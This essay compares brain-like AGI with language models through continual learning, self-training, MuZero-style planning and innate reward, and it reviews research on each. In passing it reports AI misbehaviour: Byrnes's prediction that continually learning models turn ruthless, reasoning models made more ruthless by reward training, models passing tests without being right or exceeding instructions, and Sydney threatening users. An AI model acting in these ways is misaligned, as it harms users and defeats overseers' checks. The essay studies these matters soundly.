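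Later work has scaled up the method and extended it to agents. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for a model with 284 billion weights. After an update from an unseen document, the model predicted each token of that document from the correct preceding text, with nothing else in its context window. Its first choice was right 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 points better than without the update. But this measures how well the model can recite a document when given the correct text so far, and its developers haven't yet tested it on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) proposes using a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's comments, which is closer to learning on the job.

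### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A transformer's attention layers respond to every new token, while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, don't change during use. The paper describes these as two extreme update frequencies, infinity and zero, whereas the brain works at many speeds. The brain stabilises some memories soon after learning and reorganises them later, partly by replaying them during sleep.

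Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap with a "continuum memory system", a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. Each block keeps its weights fixed for a certain number of tokens, accumulates the corrections computed from those tokens, and then applies them all at once. For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. The first would adapt faster but retain less. They say the model can partly recover forgotten knowledge because information passes between the blocks in a loop.

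The blog post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how they tested this on a Llama 3 model. They replaced its feed-forward layers with the new blocks, trained it on another 15 billion tokens, and had it learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model largely lost the first language once it started the second. With blocks at three speeds, it did nearly as well as when it had only one language to learn.

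This is better evidence of lifelong learning than Doc-to-LoRA's results, because each update starts from weights that earlier text has already changed. But two languages are a very short sequence, and pretraining already teaches a model a lot about how languages work. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that the results didn't resolve the problem of forgetting, although spreading updates over several timescales could reduce interference. The blocks also learn from whatever text comes in, so they can't distinguish discoveries from mistakes.

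Reinforcement learning during use does provide a way to select. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes updating a deployed model based on the results of its actions, while replaying past experiences to limit forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of adapting a model and finds that online reinforcement learning copes best with changes in knowledge but is sensitive to noisy rewards. Compressing the context reduced computation but didn't make models much better at learning new tasks. Of these methods, online reinforcement learning is the most like Byrnes's own examples of real continual learning, AlphaZero and the deep Q-network. It is unclear whether online reinforcement learning would keep producing new abilities for years.

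### A model that trains on its own output

Byrnes doubts that a group of language models could keep learning without outside help, even if they could update their weights. He first argued that a model trained on its own output becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. A commenter corrected his mathematics, and they agreed that the result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model produces its most probable outputs.

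Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. At temperature T, it chooses A with probability

0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, A's share is still 0.6, so training the model on a very large number of its own answers until it matches their proportions changes nothing. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, so A's share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Repeating the sampling and training at this temperature raises it to 0.84 and then 0.96. Above a temperature of 1, repetition moves the two answers toward equal probability.

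With fewer samples, the model can lose an answer even at a temperature of 1. If it writes ten answers and trains until it matches them exactly, it might write A eight times, which would move the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.8. As this repeats, the probability shifts at random until one answer disappears for good. The shifts average to zero, so the remaining answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. None of these processes depends on which answer is true.

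Byrnes also considered a more sensible loop, in which the model thinks about a problem for a while, writes up its conclusion, and trains only on the conclusion. He didn't think this was crazy, and said it might work a little. But he expected the model to get "dumber and dumber" in the long run, because it would eventually make mistakes, become confident in them through training, and use them to reach more wrong conclusions.

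Another commenter replied that the loop changes if the models do real intellectual work, run experiments and have people review the results before anyone trains on them. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose B is the right answer, and before each round of training a test accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Each round then doubles the odds of B, so its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84 over three rounds, even though the test is often wrong. If the model instead judges its own answers, and its misunderstanding leads it to accept 80 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones, the odds halve each round and B's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.25, 0.14 and 0.08.

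Byrnes fears the second case. In the first, the loop improves the model even though its test is unreliable, so he can't rule out self-training just because models make mistakes. He would have to show that as models move into new subjects, their tests will become at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. This could happen in a subject with few clear results, or if a model learned to pass a test without being right. One critic, who had long argued that learning in the context window wouldn't be enough, said this view had made his predictions worse. He now leaned slightly towards thinking that occasional training on a model's own reasoning would be enough.

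### A data centre sealed for 100 years

In another version of his sealed-box thought experiment, Byrnes takes Dario Amodei's phrase for future AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and imagines sealing actual geniuses inside for the equivalent of 100 years, again with a virtual world to explore. He says that whoever opened it would find new fields of science and new schools of philosophy.

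If the models can update their weights, his argument about the limited depth of a forward pass is no longer conclusive, because a model could learn one concept, store it in its weights, and use it to understand the next. The models could also check some of their work while sealed off. They could build a bridge in the virtual world and see whether it fell down, or use a program to check a proof. Philosophy would be harder for them to check, as it would be for the human geniuses.

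A reader of Byrnes's post argued that lifelong learning might not be necessary. No one lived through the thousands of years it took to develop mathematics. Each generation learned what it could and taught the next, which had a better starting point. Language models could also build up knowledge across generations, even if each model's weights were fixed. For example, a million copies of a future Claude Opus 9 might each work for a week, and the records of their work could go into the pretraining data for Opus 10 a month later.

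Byrnes replied that the story would be much the same if Opus 9 trained itself on the selected records. He is right that both versions need a way to select good ideas. But a lineage of models is better placed to avoid forgetting, because each new model can train on all the old data along with the new. This is replay on the largest possible scale, but it is very expensive.

A lineage would also make the depth problem easier. Each model would only have to go slightly beyond the concepts in its own weights, and its successor would start with that addition in its weights. At one generation a month, 100 years would allow 1,200 steps. This wouldn't help if a useful new concept took longer to develop than a single model could manage. But if the steps were small enough, the lineage would meet the second criterion, since it would acquire lasting knowledge and build on it.

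Existing families of models aren't good evidence that this would work in a sealed data centre, because engineers choose their training data, fix their failures and supply new human writing. Researchers could try a shorter version of Byrnes's test by putting a series of models in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics and providing no human help after the first generation. If the tenth model could solve problems that the first, even with all its notes, couldn't solve in thousands of attempts, that would be some evidence that the process works. If performance rose for three generations and then fell, Byrnes's account of accumulating errors would look much stronger.

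### Whether updating would change the kind of system

In the February 2026 interview, Byrnes said that if someone got language models to keep adding good new knowledge to their weights, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. He reasons that models in the sealed data centre would gradually replace the mostly mild habits they had learned from human writing, and some process would have to select the new habits. If that process selected habits by their results, the models would become more consequentialist over time. If it didn't, he expects the models to behave erratically and get worse at their work.

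Part of this follows from how Byrnes sorts systems, which is by the source of their competence. A language model that came to rely mainly on selection by results would belong in AlphaZero's class and would no longer count as a language model in his sense. This is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. The definition is consistent, but it makes the distinction less useful for forecasting. AGI might come from an existing company's language model with an additional training loop, and people who expected AGI from language models would then have been right in every practical respect.

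The claim about friendliness is a prediction that could fail. One reason to take it seriously is that a model tends to forget more when an update changes it more, and it can forget good behaviour. Byrnes also says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made some early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, a little more ruthless, but that companies have since found ways to limit the damage. Developers who use replay to preserve a model's knowledge could also use it to preserve good conduct, by including examples in every round of training.

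The method of selection may also matter. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whatever the prover wants, so training on the accepted proofs might improve a model's mathematics without giving it new aims. Byrnes could reply that a model working alone for years would also have to decide which problems were worth pursuing, and would learn this from success. That is plausible, but a model that wants to solve interesting problems won't necessarily be ruthless towards people. To show that it would be, Byrnes needs a separate argument about which kinds of reward produce which kinds of motive.

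Safety checks would go out of date in either case. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this loss of certification as the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models. It proposes a way for a model to keep updating its weights without changing the released file, but reviewers would still have to find out how the model's behaviour had changed.

To test Byrnes's prediction fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as open-ended learning and measure it separately from conduct. Otherwise they could say of any model that stayed friendly that its learning wasn't "real", and no result could count against him. They could use the series of models in the simulated world and, after each round, also record how often the models cheated on tests or exceeded their instructions. If the models kept building new concepts and their conduct stayed the same, Byrnes would be wrong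 about friendliness.

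## Model-based planning as a dividing line

Updating its weights would let a language model store more knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the model decides what to do. The third criterion, model-based reinforcement learning, requires the system to choose actions by predicting their results, as the hungry mouse did in the maze. Byrnes groups the brain with MuZero on his map of algorithms, so MuZero is a natural standard of comparison for language models.

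### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without any built-in knowledge of their rules. It consists of three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has seen so far into an internal state, a long list of numbers.
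- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes an internal state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) looks at an internal state and outputs a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (the expected future reward).

The functions g and f let the program explore moves it hasn't made. Suppose f gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. A separate search procedure simulates playing A, and the resulting position has a good value, 0.4. It then simulates the opponent's best reply, and the value drops to −0.6. Move B stays at about 0.2 however the opponent replies, so the search simulates B more often. MuZero runs 800 of these simulations for each move in a board game. If 600 of them begin with B, the search gives B a probability of 0.75, and the program chooses its move using these new probabilities.

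After playing, MuZero trains all three functions together on what happened. It takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs its model forward through the moves it actually made, and adds up the errors for the starting position and the next five steps:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

The predicted reward should match the reward the program received, and the predicted value should match the game's outcome. The policy should match the search's result, so in the example f learns to favour B before any search. The next search then starts from better initial estimates. Training also applies a small penalty to large weights.

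By the end of training, MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which means it chose moves from its learned policy without looking ahead. More search improved its Atari scores only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 simulations. Yet when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training method with a model-free one on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Planning can therefore be important while a system is learning but contribute little once it is trained, which makes it harder to classify a system by watching it act.

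### What a reasoning model has in place of each part

A language model trained to reason can do something that looks similar. Faced with the same choice, it might write that A looks strong, then that the opponent could block it, and then move on to B. The table compares the parts of the two processes.

| MuZero | A language model writing a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Internal state | Internal activity for the text so far |
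| Prediction of what an imagined action leads to | A written prediction, from the same network |
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token |
| Value | Usually a written verdict such as "this fails" |
| Search procedure | None; the network itself continues, backtracks or stops |
| Training on what happened | Mostly reward for the final answer |

The last two rows contain the main differences. MuZero's search is an ordinary program that always passes values from imagined positions back to the moves that led there. A reasoning model's final answer is not guaranteed to follow from the comparison it has just written. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) describes existing reasoning models as typically committing to a line of reasoning without evaluating which direction would be most effective. Training also treats predictions differently. If a reasoning model wrongly predicts the result of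 an action but still reaches the right answer, rewarding the answer makes the wrong prediction more probable, along with the rest of the output.

Engineers can supply the missing parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one well-known method, Tree of Thoughts, using a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The language model proposes three first steps and rates each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An ordinary search program discards the impossible ones and prompts the model for next steps from the rest. The search might keep 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4, and finish with 6 × 4 = 24.

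Other researchers have added explicit predictions about the environment. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a web agent in which one model proposes several actions, a world model predicts the page each would lead to, and a value model picks the best. The developers found that scoring the predicted page worked better than scoring the action alone. Several methods from 2026 also train an agent to predict the results of its own actions while learning from reward, which supplies much of what is missing in the last row of the table. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) traces this work to the research tradition that produced MuZero. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers trained a language model specifically to simulate seven kinds of agent environment.

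An agent with all these additions would have a counterpart for every part of MuZero and still have a pretrained language model at its centre. It is harder to determine whether a language model without these additions already performs some of the same functions internally.

### Whether prediction produces a world model

Training a network to predict sequences might give it a world model without anyone designing one. Researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

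The classic evidence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how the network's internal activity came to represent the board. In later experiments, researchers altered this internal board and the network's behaviour changed accordingly, which showed that the network was using it. But Transformer also describes a network that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York City even though its internal map was full of nonsensical routes.

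The most striking contrary result concerns planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 percent of the variation. The researchers then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law:

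F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The transformer's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described these predictions and got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The transformer could predict the orbits without learning the law of gravity, though. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple orbit that the network could continue by geometry, as Kepler did before Newton. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the failed experiment and argues that such built-in assumptions guide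 which world model a transformer learns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by training them further to draw the board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the boards they drew frequently matched those on the real ones. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

MuZero's training has a similar effect. Its internal states only have to give the right rewards, values and policies, so they don't have to match the real board or contain enough information to reconstruct it. If a system needs a full and accurate picture of its environment to count as model-based, MuZero might not qualify. But an incomplete picture hurts performance when the task changes. In the Othello experiments, networks that kept better track of the board also did better on new questions, such as which player had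 more pieces. This limits how general a world model is, but the problem isn't specific to systems that learn by prediction.

### A proof that general agents need a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that an agent can't become competent at a wide range of long tasks this way.

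They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Any state can be reached from any other, and the chance that an action leads to a given result never changes. The agent receives goals that may consist of up to *n* steps in sequence. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, an outsider can then work out an estimate P̂ purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

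|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof has the agent choose between pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 70 percent of pushes, and the agent must choose between making it open at most *k* times in 10 pushes and making it open more than *k* times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so it chooses "more than *k*" up to *k* = 6 and switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 7. We can infer from the switch that the door opens about 70 percent of the time, without asking the agent for a prediction.

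The estimate improves slowly as the goals get longer. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps. Lowering that limit to 0.0105 requires goals of 5,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

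The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only have to achieve results immediately after their next action, because their choices needn't reveal anything about how the environment works. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything, which neither people nor language models can do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to less general agents.

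If the theorem applies to AGI, any AGI will contain a world model, whether it is brain-like or based on a language model, so having one can't distinguish the two. But the theorem uses "contain" in such a weak sense that a gigantic table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also contain a world model, even though it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

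### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To find out whether a language model plans, researchers have to look inside it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also inserted the pattern for an unrelated word while the model was completing 25 sample poems, and it ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

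*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model is planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" comes next. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" internally, but that alone is not planning, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the answer.

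Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. The smallest model always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion weights, usually wrote "an" where it should. Suppressing the model's internal pattern for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Rhyming couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could change the larger models' rhyme in about 40 percent of attempts, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Even the largest model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

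Other studies of open models differ on how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a plan at the line break, where Anthropic's researchers had found one. They could read information about the coming rhyme there in the largest models of all three families they studied. But when they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B, at most 63 percent of the time. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, which lets a model rhyme without planning ahead.

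Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining produces so little planning because the training text supplies the correct words leading up to a later word, even when the model has failed to prepare for it. The failure therefore rarely hurts the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, which may create more pressure to plan. If so, the shift towards reinforcement learning could make language models more like MuZero without changing their architecture.

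Some experimental models also do their intermediate reasoning in hidden activity instead of text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked one such model's preferred answer step by step on multiple-choice questions. The model switched from an early preference 32 percent of the time, usually to the correct answer. It was choosing among given answers rather than actions, but the result shows that a network can learn to revise its choices without a separate search program.

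### Written plans that don't affect the move

Most current reasoning models plan in text, which is easier to study. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play one another at four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They chose this game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. Companies usually release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the detailed analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available. For each of 9,696 turns, another language model extracted every move and reply the player had considered and arranged them as a tree.

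Models that considered more moves won more often. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also played better with the same weights when the researchers set it to think for longer. But the benefit came from considering more alternatives. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for this. On average, the models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

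Chen and colleagues then asked whether the deeper parts of the tree affected the model's choice. Suppose move X scores 0.8 on the immediate board and move Y scores 0.3, but after the opponent's best replies, which the model also writes out, X is worth −0.5 and Y is worth 0.4. A player who uses the whole tree should choose Y, while a short-sighted player should choose X. The short-sighted rule predicted the moves better for every model the researchers analysed. On turns where the two rules disagreed and only one predicted the model's move, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers deleted paragraphs from the reasoning, they also found that the model's choice depended mostly on those about immediate moves.

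This is the clearest evidence that written reasoning differs from MuZero's search, which always carries the results of deeper positions back to the first move. But Chen and colleagues tested none of the leading systems of late 2026, their scoring formula only approximates how the models judge a position, and developers could reward a model for using its own look-ahead. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write out a search in its chain of thought without using what it finds at deeper positions to choose its first move.

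### How much people plan

People playing the same game look four to six moves ahead, and skilled players look further than beginners. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that a model that searches a tree predicts people's moves better than a short-sighted one. The comparison with language models isn't quite fair, because the researchers inferred people's search depth from the moves they made, whereas Chen and colleagues counted moves that models had written down. A language model might consider further moves internally without writing them down. Chen and colleagues note that people new to a game also seem to use quick, shallow simulations.

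The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests more directly whether people use a model. In one version, a player chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to the red planet on 70 percent of trips and to the blue planet on the rest, and rocket B does the reverse. Each planet sometimes gives a reward, with a probability that changes slowly. Suppose the player takes rocket A, happens to land on the blue planet and wins a reward. A model-free learner takes rocket A again because that choice led to a reward. A model-based learner takes rocket B because it is more likely to reach the blue planet.

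People's choices typically show a mixture of both patterns, so human decisions aren't purely model-based either. The test can also mislead. After enough practice, a player could follow a rule such as "after a win on the blue planet, take rocket B" without imagining anything, and the choices alone would look like planning.

While a rat is standing still, the place cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a route. Neuroscientists call this replay. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) found that before rats set off for a remembered goal, these sequences tended to trace the path they were about to take. Together with the evidence that rats seemed to imagine both branches of a maze, this finding is good evidence that brains simulate possible futures. But replay also happens during sleep, when there is no immediate choice to make, so some of it probably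 serves memory. None of this evidence shows that the brain builds a large search tree and passes values back through it, as MuZero does.

### A passage Byrnes deleted

An earlier version of Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI listed some ingredients that seemed "mostly or totally absent" from the most popular AI algorithms. His example was the ability to form a thought such as "I'm going to the store", which combines an immediate action with short-term and long-term predictions and a flexible plan, all within a world model that also supports reasoning about causes and about what might have happened instead.

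A reader suggested that an agent planning in a chain of thought might qualify. Byrnes deleted the whole passage. He said something like it was true, but "would take some work to pin down" and wasn't very relevant to the post. The new version makes only the broader claim that the complete architecture hasn't been invented yet.

The passage was Byrnes's most specific description of how brain-like planning differs from what AI already does. He didn't concede that language models have such thoughts, but he has left the difference undefined. An agent that writes "I'll go to the shop, which closes at six, so I should leave now" has combined an action, a prediction and a plan in one sentence. To argue that this isn't brain-like planning, Byrnes would have to say what the sentence lacks. One possible answer, based on the four-in-a-row experiment, is that in a real plan, changing the prediction would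 change the action.

By that standard, language models sometimes plan. If a client tells a travel agent built on a language model that she now prefers trains to planes, the agent can produce a new itinerary without retraining, much as the mouse changed direction when it became hungry. The agent might be using a learned habit of following instructions, but the two-step task leaves a similar doubt about people. If planning is judged by function, people and language models differ in degree, with people apparently making better use of long chains of prediction.

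Judged by mechanism, the criterion separates MuZero from an ordinary reasoning model, but it doesn't clearly put the brain on MuZero's side. On Byrnes's account, the cortex produces one thought, other circuits score it, and the cortex replaces it if the score is low. This is at least as similar to a language model writing an idea, judging it and trying another as it is to MuZero running 800 simulations arranged in a tree. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to compare options before answering is arguably also model-based in the minimal sense that Byrnes applies to the brain. The brain still differs in that separate circuits score its thoughts and innate drives supply the reward behind those scores, but a language-model agent with an added value model also has a separate scorer.

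## A built-in reward function as a dividing line

A brain's separate scoring circuits need a rule for what counts as good, and under the fourth criterion that rule comes from outside the learning process. Byrnes locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of his Steering Subsystem. In the preprint version of his series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function. Developers also use rewards to train language models, so the criterion separates the two classes only if reward plays a different role in each.

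### Circuits for hunger, pain and parenting

Small innate circuits drive some basic needs. In mice, a group of hypothalamic cells called AgRP neurons becomes active when the animal is short of food. Aponte and colleagues (2011) altered these neurons so that light would switch them on, and well-fed mice began eating within minutes, with no training. Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice also learn from this activity, coming to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were active, as if hunger were a punishment. Pain has its own route through the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that relays injury signals.

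Some social behaviour works similarly. Virgin male mice usually attack newborn pups, while mothers and fathers look after them. Wu and colleagues (2014) studied a group of cells at the front of the hypothalamus that is active during parenting. Destroying these cells badly impaired parental care in both sexes. Activating them with light made virgin males groom pups instead of attacking them.

Kohl and colleagues (2018) then traced where the cells send their signals. One set of connections promoted grooming. Another, to a region with many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach a pup. So the same small group of cells seems to both control a behaviour and supply a motive, the two jobs Byrnes gives the Steering Subsystem. But these experiments don't show that every human desire starts in the Steering Subsystem.

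### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine neurons seem to report how far events differ from what the animal expected, rather than reward itself. The standard formula is the bracketed part of the learning rule for the thirsty mouse:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

Suppose a light always comes on just before a monkey gets juice, but the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. The juice is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. After training, the value of seeing the light is 1 and the value of waiting for the light is 0. When the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.

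Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described this pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired a burst when the monkeys saw the light that predicted juice, didn't respond to the juice when it came as expected, and fired below their normal rate when it didn't come. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether the signal causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the sugar, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. When the researchers triggered a burst of dopamine activity as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue.

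Whether dopamine signals a reward prediction error is still disputed. Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine release in mice fits better with a method that looks back from a reward to its likely causes. But even if the prediction-error account is right, it doesn't distinguish brains from language models. GRPO, a training method for language models that compares each attempt with the average of its group, also learns from the gap between actual and expected reward. A prediction error also can't determine what is rewarding, because the reward is an input to the formula.

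### How fixed circuits can reward learned concepts

In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever puzzled over how evolution could make people innately care about their standing in society. He could easily imagine how it made the smell of food attractive, because a smell is a chemical signal, but a brain can only work out social standing after a great deal of processing. He considered whether genes might point to the place in the cortex where such a concept ends up, but rejected the idea because children who have had half their brain removed can still develop the usual regions in the other half.

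Byrnes's answer relies on learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors. He builds them from what *Big picture of motivation* calls short-term predictors, which learn to predict a signal perhaps a fraction of a second before it arrives. Suppose a crude innate detector in the brainstem makes a child flinch at small, dark, scuttling shapes. The child's cortex has developed its own concept of a spider, and the neurons for that concept tend to be active just before the flinch, so an assessor learns to predict the flinch from them. If someone later says "There's a spider on your back", the detector isn't triggered, but the concept becomes active, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the innate circuits react. The genes only had to specify the detector and which signal the assessor should predict.

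Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, used the spider example to explain Byrnes's theory to Patel in December 2025. More broadly, he suggested that machine-learning researchers like simple training objectives, such as predicting the next token, but evolution may have given the brain many complicated ones for different regions and stages of development. He pointed to evidence that the innate parts of the brain have more varied cell types than the learning parts. Siletti and colleagues (2023) sampled more than three million cells from human brains and found especially high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. This would be expected if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits, although a cell's type doesn't reveal what its circuit does.

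The spider mechanism is plausible for fear but harder to apply to Sutskever's example, since nobody has identified a crude detector for being respected. Byrnes, who has spent years on this problem, guesses in *Foom & Doom 2* that the genome specifies compassion and the wish to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but he doesn't claim to know what those lines are.

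Sutskever also suggested that emotions are part of the human value function. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Byrnes's theory would explain this, because without scores for his thoughts the man would have had no basis for choosing one option over another. But this is a single case, and brain damage rarely affects only one function.

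### Where a language model's reward comes from

Developers often turn human preferences into reward by asking people to choose between two answers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, assuming that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. When someone chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The finished reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

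A language model can also compare the answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between two answers using a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful one, and its choices help train the reward model. Language models can supply rewards outside conversation too. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that they excelled at producing rewards for training another agent on a range of interactive tasks, even without task-specific training. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program that checks the answer.

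The table compares these sources with the Steering Subsystem as Byrnes describes it.

| Source of reward | Who specifies it | Is it learned? | Does it still shape the system in use? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Subsystem | Evolution | Mostly not | Yes, throughout life | All purposeful behaviour |
| Reward model trained on preferences | People who compare answers | Yes | Usually not | Mainly manner and helpfulness |
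| Written principles applied by a model | Developers | The judging is; the principles aren't | Usually not | Mainly conduct |
| Program that checks answers | Programmers | No | Usually not | Much of the skill at long reasoning |

The first two points don't separate the classes. Someone or something outside the learner specifies the reward in every case, and a proof checker is at least as fixed as the hypothalamus. Asterisk calls the Steering Subsystem "relatively static", which allows for some change with experience. Byrnes thinks a good reward function for brain-like AGI would look more like readable code than a trained network, so in that respect a checking program is the closest existing equivalent.

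The two kinds of system differ more clearly in whether reward still operates during use. A developer could delete the reward model after training and the language model would behave exactly as before. A person's hypothalamus keeps supplying reward and also affects current decisions. Rats short of salt, for example, will approach a cue they used to avoid. But this difference comes from how developers deploy language models. If they trained a model by reinforcement during use, its reward function would keep shaping it too.

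The remaining difference is how much behaviour depends on reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that training language models on human feedback only puts "a gentle thumb on the scale", whereas a brain-like AGI would have to build all its behaviour from reward.

He supports this by comparing the effects of limiting reinforcement in the two kinds of system. A language model trained too hard to score well on its reward model produces nonsense that scores well, so the penalty for drifting from the original weights protects its abilities. If developers limited a brain-like AGI in the same way, it would never acquire any abilities. This describes training on human feedback well, but is less accurate for training with checkable answers.

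### Setting reward to zero

If every reward during training had been zero, MuZero would still be making random moves. A language model would still have its pretraining, so it would write fluent text, answer many questions if prompted in the right way, and solve some mathematics problems.

Microsoft's widely used Bing chatbot of 2023, known as Sydney, may have been a real example of a language model trained without reinforcement learning. Byrnes says it had only pretraining and training on chosen examples, though his source is another commenter, not Microsoft. Sydney threatened some of its users, but in good English, and *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* describes its craziness as having a very human flavour.

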